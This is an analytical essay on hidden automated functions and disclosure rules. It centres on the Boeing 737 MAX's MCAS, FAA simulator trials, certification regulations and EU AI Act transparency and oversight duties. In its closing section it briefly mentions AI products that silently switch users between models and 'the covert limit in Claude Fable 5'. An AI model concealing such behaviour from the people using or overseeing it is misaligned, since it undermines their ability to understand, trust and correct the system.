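The FAA and Boeing tested the redesign with four airline crews, three from American carriers and one from abroad. Each crew flew at least four of seven prepared scenarios. Boeing chose the scenarios for how hard they would be to detect and manage, and the FAA accepted the choice. In one, a vane broke off just after the aircraft reached the speed for raising the nose. In another, a vane's reading was off by 40 degrees. Others included an error small enough to pass the new 5.5-degree comparison, and a computer that sent false trim commands. Nobody told the crews which actions to take.

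This was a great improvement on the earlier tests, but four crews can reveal only common mistakes. If one crew in ten would misread a failure, there is still about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) that all four get it right. The pilots also came from airlines that flew the MAX and were tested after two crashes had made MCAS famous, so they had more reason to suspect the trim than the Lion Air crews did.

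### Removing dormant code

No scenario will include a function that everyone has forgotten, but engineers can find such a function by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. For the redesign, Boeing traced in both directions between its own design requirements and its supplier's software requirements. Code that no requirement calls for is either undocumented or unused, and somebody has to justify or delete it.

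Tracing software to its requirements cannot show that the requirements are safe. The advisory board reviewed the new MAX software in May 2019 and was satisfied that it met its requirements. A more detailed safety analysis then led Boeing to change those requirements.

Deleting code is itself risky, as Knight Capital found. A safer sequence than Knight's is to retire the old flag permanently, delete the code, check that all installed copies match, and only then start the new function under a new flag.

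### Whether more information overloads operators

Boeing defended its manual by arguing that pilots should not get more information than they need, and the gaps Sarter and Woods found in trained pilots' knowledge give that concern some support. Adding alerts could be worse than adding pages to the manual, because alerts compete for pilots' attention during an emergency.

The simulator trials for the MAX give some evidence about alerts. In the redesigned aircraft, a failed angle-of-attack vane still triggers the stick shaker and the speed and altitude disagreement alerts. It now also triggers AOA DISAGREE on every aircraft and, once the flaps are retracted, the SPEED TRIM FAIL light. Crews therefore get at least as many alerts as the Lion Air pilots did, and in most aircraft more. Yet the FAA judged the workload manageable for a properly trained crew. It had concluded that MCAS's repeated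 nose-down movements contributed most to workload in the accidents. When the advisory board's pilots tried the old version, they had to give the trim considerable attention to keep control of pitch.

This suggests that extra alerts do less harm than a function that keeps undoing what the pilot has done. However, Boeing had changed the software, the checklists and the training together, so the trials cannot separate the effect of the extra alerts from the rest.

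A second set of trials supports the other side. Some foreign regulators wanted pilots to be able to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA agreed that less noise in the cockpit would help, and tested the revised checklist with six pilots in 42 simulated cases totalling 15.5 hours. The pilots eventually found and pulled the right breaker, but they could not do so with their belts properly fastened or without taking too much attention from flying, and one had to leave his seat. The FAA also considered what would happen if a pilot pulled a neighbouring breaker by mistake. In one such case, the shaker stopped but the aircraft developed new faults that were hard to notice.

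The FAA decided that the extra step was more dangerous than the noise of a false stick shaker. It had rated a false stick shaker as a major failure, meaning one that reduces safety margins but doesn't prevent the crew from doing their job. So a checklist step that looks sensible can do more harm than good, and only a trial is likely to show this.

Alerts also need an order of priority. A failed vane can trigger two amber alerts, IAS DISAGREE for airspeed and ALT DISAGREE for altitude. The altitude checklist began with checking the altimeter settings. The airspeed checklist sent pilots to steps they should do immediately from memory, which call for a red warning under the alerting rules. The FAA's advisory board asked Boeing to rank the alerts properly, but that needed a longer-term solution and was still unresolved when the MAX returned to service.

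None of these trials compared a short manual with a long one, so they do not show whether another page on MCAS would have made pilots forget something more useful. But pilots spend time reading a manual on the ground, whereas an alert takes their attention in flight, so evidence that alerts distract is a weak reason for leaving a function out of the manual.

### Layered documentation

Makers can reduce how much operators have to read by putting information in layers. For MCAS, the first layer would be a line in the summary of differences between the old and new aircraft: "MCAS can trim nose-down, and pulling the column will not stop it." The operations manual would have a paragraph like the one above. A reference chapter would give thresholds, inputs and failure modes for instructors, engineers and curious pilots. The emergency checklist would contain only actions.

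Each reader then gets the information they need at the time. The trigger threshold, for example, is necessary for an instructor planning a simulator session but not for a pilot whose control column is shaking.

It is hard to decide what goes in the first layer. If designers classify a function as a small addition, they will put it in the third layer, where few pilots look. McDonnell Douglas's manuals were layered in a sense, and the page on thrust restoration was under a heading about noise. It is better to put a function in the first layer if it can overcome the operator's usual response, even if it rarely acts.

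Pilots need more time to follow a procedure that is split across checklists. The advisory board noticed that the IAS DISAGREE checklist had a single step, which sent pilots to another checklist elsewhere in the handbook. It asked whether Boeing could put both under one title, as on the 747, but later accepted separate checklists because of the new training and the previous 737's record.

The board also warned that airlines and national regulators sometimes write handbooks that differ from the approved flight manual. Each extra document is another place where an entry can be left out or become outdated. Reading also does not replace practice, because pilots who have felt MCAS trim against them in a simulator are more likely to recognise it than pilots who have only read about it.

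### The American rules on design and alerting

Three American regulations for large airliners bear most directly on hidden functions. Federal rules number them 14 CFR 25.1309, 25.1302 and 25.1322.

The rule on system safety, 25.1309, requires manufacturers to analyse how their systems can fail. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) sets out the scale that many manufacturers use with the FAA's acceptance. Under this scale, a catastrophic failure may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million, and a major one no more than once in 100,000.

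In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 3 million hours together, the limits would allow 30 major failures a year, one hazardous failure about every three years, and one catastrophic failure in more than 300 years. Rating a failure one step too low therefore allows it to happen 100 times as often.

Section 25.1309 would have prevented the MAX's reliance on a single angle-of-attack vane if Boeing had correctly rated the hazard of an unwanted MCAS movement. But the rating relied on an assumption about how pilots would respond, and the rule offers little protection against a wrong assumption. Because the rule also concerns how often something fails, a manufacturer can meet its limits with a function that no pilot has heard of.

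The rule on crew equipment, 25.1302, addresses the problem more directly. It requires manufacturers to give pilots the information they need for their tasks. Equipment behaviour that matters to flying the aircraft must also be "predictable and unambiguous" and let pilots intervene. The FAA used this rule for its trials with the four airline crews. Anyone applying it honestly to the original MCAS would have questioned how the control column worked, because pulling the column stopped the trim at some times and not at others.

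The rule's weakness is that it leaves room for argument about which functions matter to the crew. It covers equipment intended for pilots to use and assumes they have been trained on it. A manufacturer that believes a function is "transparent" to pilots, as Boeing described MCAS, can argue that they do not use it and need no information or training on it.

Rule 25.1322 requires alerts to help pilots identify what is wrong and decide what to do. It ranks them by urgency, with red for those that need immediate action and amber for those that can wait a little. The rule also covers false alerts, and FAA guidance calls for a way to silence a false alert that interferes with safe flying. The FAA did not require a way to silence the MAX's stick shaker because of how it had rated a false activation.

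This rule governs the quality of alerts much more than which functions need one. It would have been a reason to ask why the AOA DISAGREE alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it would not by itself have led to a light showing that MCAS was acting.

### The 2020 aircraft certification act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, partly because of how Boeing had presented MCAS. Section 105 instructs the FAA to require manufacturers of large airliners to submit "safety critical information", which the Federal Register notice summarises in five categories:

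- Any system that can operate something necessary for control of the aircraft, or affect its flight path or airspeed, without a command from the crew.
- The autopilot and autothrottle, including how they fail and how they indicate their modes.
- Failures or conditions that the manufacturer expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic result.
- Any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it.
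- Safety assessments for the systems in the first two categories, and for others whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The first category is close to a definition of an automated control function. MCAS fits it regardless of its name or origin, and also fits the fourth category. The manufacturer must submit the information directly to the FAA, even when the agency has delegated approval to the manufacturer's own employees.

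After the first submission, a manufacturer must still report a discovery or design change that would materially alter what it told the FAA. This requirement would have covered the increase in MCAS's authority. The act also requires the FAA to set milestones for reconsidering whether a changed system has become novel or unusual.

Section 105 also instructs the FAA to ensure that flight manuals describe how systems in the first category work and what the crew should do if one fails or behaves abnormally. This is the clearest legal response to the March 2016 deletion, because the FAA could no longer agree to remove such a system from the manual on the ground that pilots would rarely encounter it.

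Implementation of the act has been slow. The FAA proposed rules on disclosures to the agency in January 2024, just over three years after the act. Companies that already hold approvals would have 90 days from the final rule to submit any known information they have not yet submitted. The agency expected the extra cost to be minimal because manufacturers already submit much of the information, which suggests that the proposal would change less than the act's origins might imply. It would mainly make manufacturers label safety-critical information that they might otherwise leave scattered through certification files, which was the problem the FAA had with MCAS.

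Some functions would still go undisclosed. The load reduction device on the MAX's engines does not obviously fall into the first category, because it neither steers the aircraft nor operates its controls. It would fall into the third only if the manufacturer expected a hazardous result, and Boeing at first did not think the smoke was a safety issue. Functions that the company has forgotten would also go undisclosed.

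The act excludes supplemental type certificates, which cover modifications to an approved design, but these modifications can affect what pilots know. The FAA's advisory board found that the MAX's head-up display, which another company supplies under such a certificate, did not show the AOA DISAGREE message. A captain looking through it would not have seen the alert there, even though it appeared on the screen below.

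### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places similar duties on companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, judging creditworthiness and running an electricity supply safely. The act uses "deployer" for any organisation that uses such a system in its work, whether or not it builds a product on someone else's model.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use them properly. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities, its limits, known circumstances that could create risks, and any changes they planned in advance. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice unexpected behavior, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

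Together these come close to the practices of telling operators about a function and letting them override it. If a hiring system sometimes passed applications to a weaker model without notice, the people overseeing it would have trouble interpreting its scores, and the provider would have trouble showing that it complied.

Neither article applies to these systems yet. They were due to apply to the first high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

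The articles would not have applied to most of the functions described here. MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers wrote, and the act's definition of AI is aimed at systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Aircraft also come mainly under separate aviation law. The switches between models in ChatGPT and Codex are closer to what the articles cover, but a general chatbot or coding tool is not high-risk merely because people rely on it. For the same reason, the articles would probably not have covered the covert limit in Claude Fable 5.

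Even for a high-risk system, Article 13 does not specifically require a list of functions that act without a command. The provider must judge whether a router or a trimming function counts as one of the system's limits, and could decide it is too minor to mention. The instructions also go to the deployer, who could file them and teach staff only the basic screens, although the act separately calls for deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary training.
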